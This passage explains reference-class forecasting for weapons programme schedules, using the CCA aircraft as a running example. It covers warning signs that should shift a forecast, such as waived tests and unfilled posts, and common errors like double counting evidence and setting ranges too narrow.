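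The same rule works for schedules. Suppose a manager expects a new project to take the planned 48 months, while the reference class suggests 64. If the manager would be right 65 per cent of the time when picking which of two projects will finish first, the measure is 0.3, and the forecast is 64 + 0.3 × (48 − 64), or about 59 months. By their formula, the range around the forecast is still about 95 per cent as wide as before (√(1 − 0.3²)). They admitted in 1977 that nobody had systematically tested these procedures, so the rule is best used as a rough guide.

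These signs are the most useful in the record so far:

| Sign | How to check it | Which way to move |
|---|---|---|
| Immature technology at the start | Look for critical technologies at readiness level 6 or below, or a programme that has not listed them | All dates later |
| A fixed final date while earlier steps slip | Compare this year's test and review dates with last year's | IOC later, and more faults after it |
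| "90 per cent complete" | Ask what is in the last 10 per cent, and count what the customer has accepted | No earlier, and later if integration remains |
| Waived or shortened tests | Compare the test plan with the number of trials that actually took place | Delivery and IOC earlier, reliable fielding later |
| Unfilled test posts | Compare authorised posts with staff in post, and with the number of programmes they cover | Reliable fielding later, and harder to confirm |

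Fixed final dates are the easiest to turn into numbers. Suppose the CCA factories plan to deliver about four aircraft a month from January 2028. If the first delivery slips by a year and the final date stays the same, they need to deliver more than six a month. A forecaster should check whether the factories have been enlarged, because if they haven't, the final date will probably slip too.

A sign should change the forecast only if it distinguishes the new project from the reference class. GAO found that 45 per cent of the American programmes on the fast route had started with immature technology, so finding immature technology in another programme is not surprising. It is more informative to find that a programme has mature technology and has met its test dates, in which case the forecast should put more weight on the quick class.

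Staffing is different because it has changed for many programmes at once. Most of the programme offices GAO questioned for its 2026 assessment reported not refilling vacant acquisition posts. The older programmes in the reference class mostly didn't face this, which is a reason to move forecasts for new American programmes in general a little later.

Signs that point the other way include ordinary units choosing to use an early version, which is probably the best of them, and a second supplier's software already running on the system. The next test for the CCA is whether the air force picks its main software supplier by summer 2027. Doing so would be modest good news about the software. If the air force misses that date but keeps the 2030 one, the programme will have shown the second sign in the table.

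### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count one cause of delay twice. The Indian figures already include delays from changing requirements, late user trials and late supply orders. ThePrint lists the last two among the laboratories' main reasons for asking for extensions. Adding a third to the CCA's 72-month median to allow for changing requirements would move the median date from mid-2032 to mid-2034, which would be right only if the CCA's requirements change much more than those of the Indian projects did.

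A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a programme has a 33 per cent chance of being on time, which is odds of 1 to 2, and that waived tests appear in 60 per cent of late projects and 30 per cent of punctual ones (invented figures). Waived tests then halve the odds to 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance. If unfilled test posts appeared at the same rates, they would halve the odds again to 1 to 8, or 11 per cent. But if the programme waived the tests because it had nobody to run them, both signs reflect the same staff shortage, and the forecast should stay near 20 per cent.

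Choosing the reference class after seeing the results is harder to spot. A supporter of the CCA can pick Maven and the F-15EX, and a critic can pick the Tejas and the Arjun tank. The choice is difficult even in good faith because, as Cantarelli and colleagues describe, a narrow class resembles the new project more closely but leaves fewer cases, which makes the result less reliable. It helps to write down the rule for including projects before looking at how late they were, and to try a second class, as with the American missiles.

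Forecasters also make their ranges too narrow. In studies reported by Kahneman and Tversky, people gave ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the right answer, but the answer fell outside more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters did much better because they make the same kind of forecast every day and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody gets that much practice with weapons programmes. A forecaster who gives a five-year window for the CCA should check it against the curve, where the middle 80 per cent runs from before the due date to 2040.

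Another mistake is to leave the forecast alone until the deadline. Each interim date is a small test of the forecast, so it helps to record every year which steps have slipped and the new probability. If the probability has not changed in three years, either there has been no news from the programme or the forecaster has not been checking for it.
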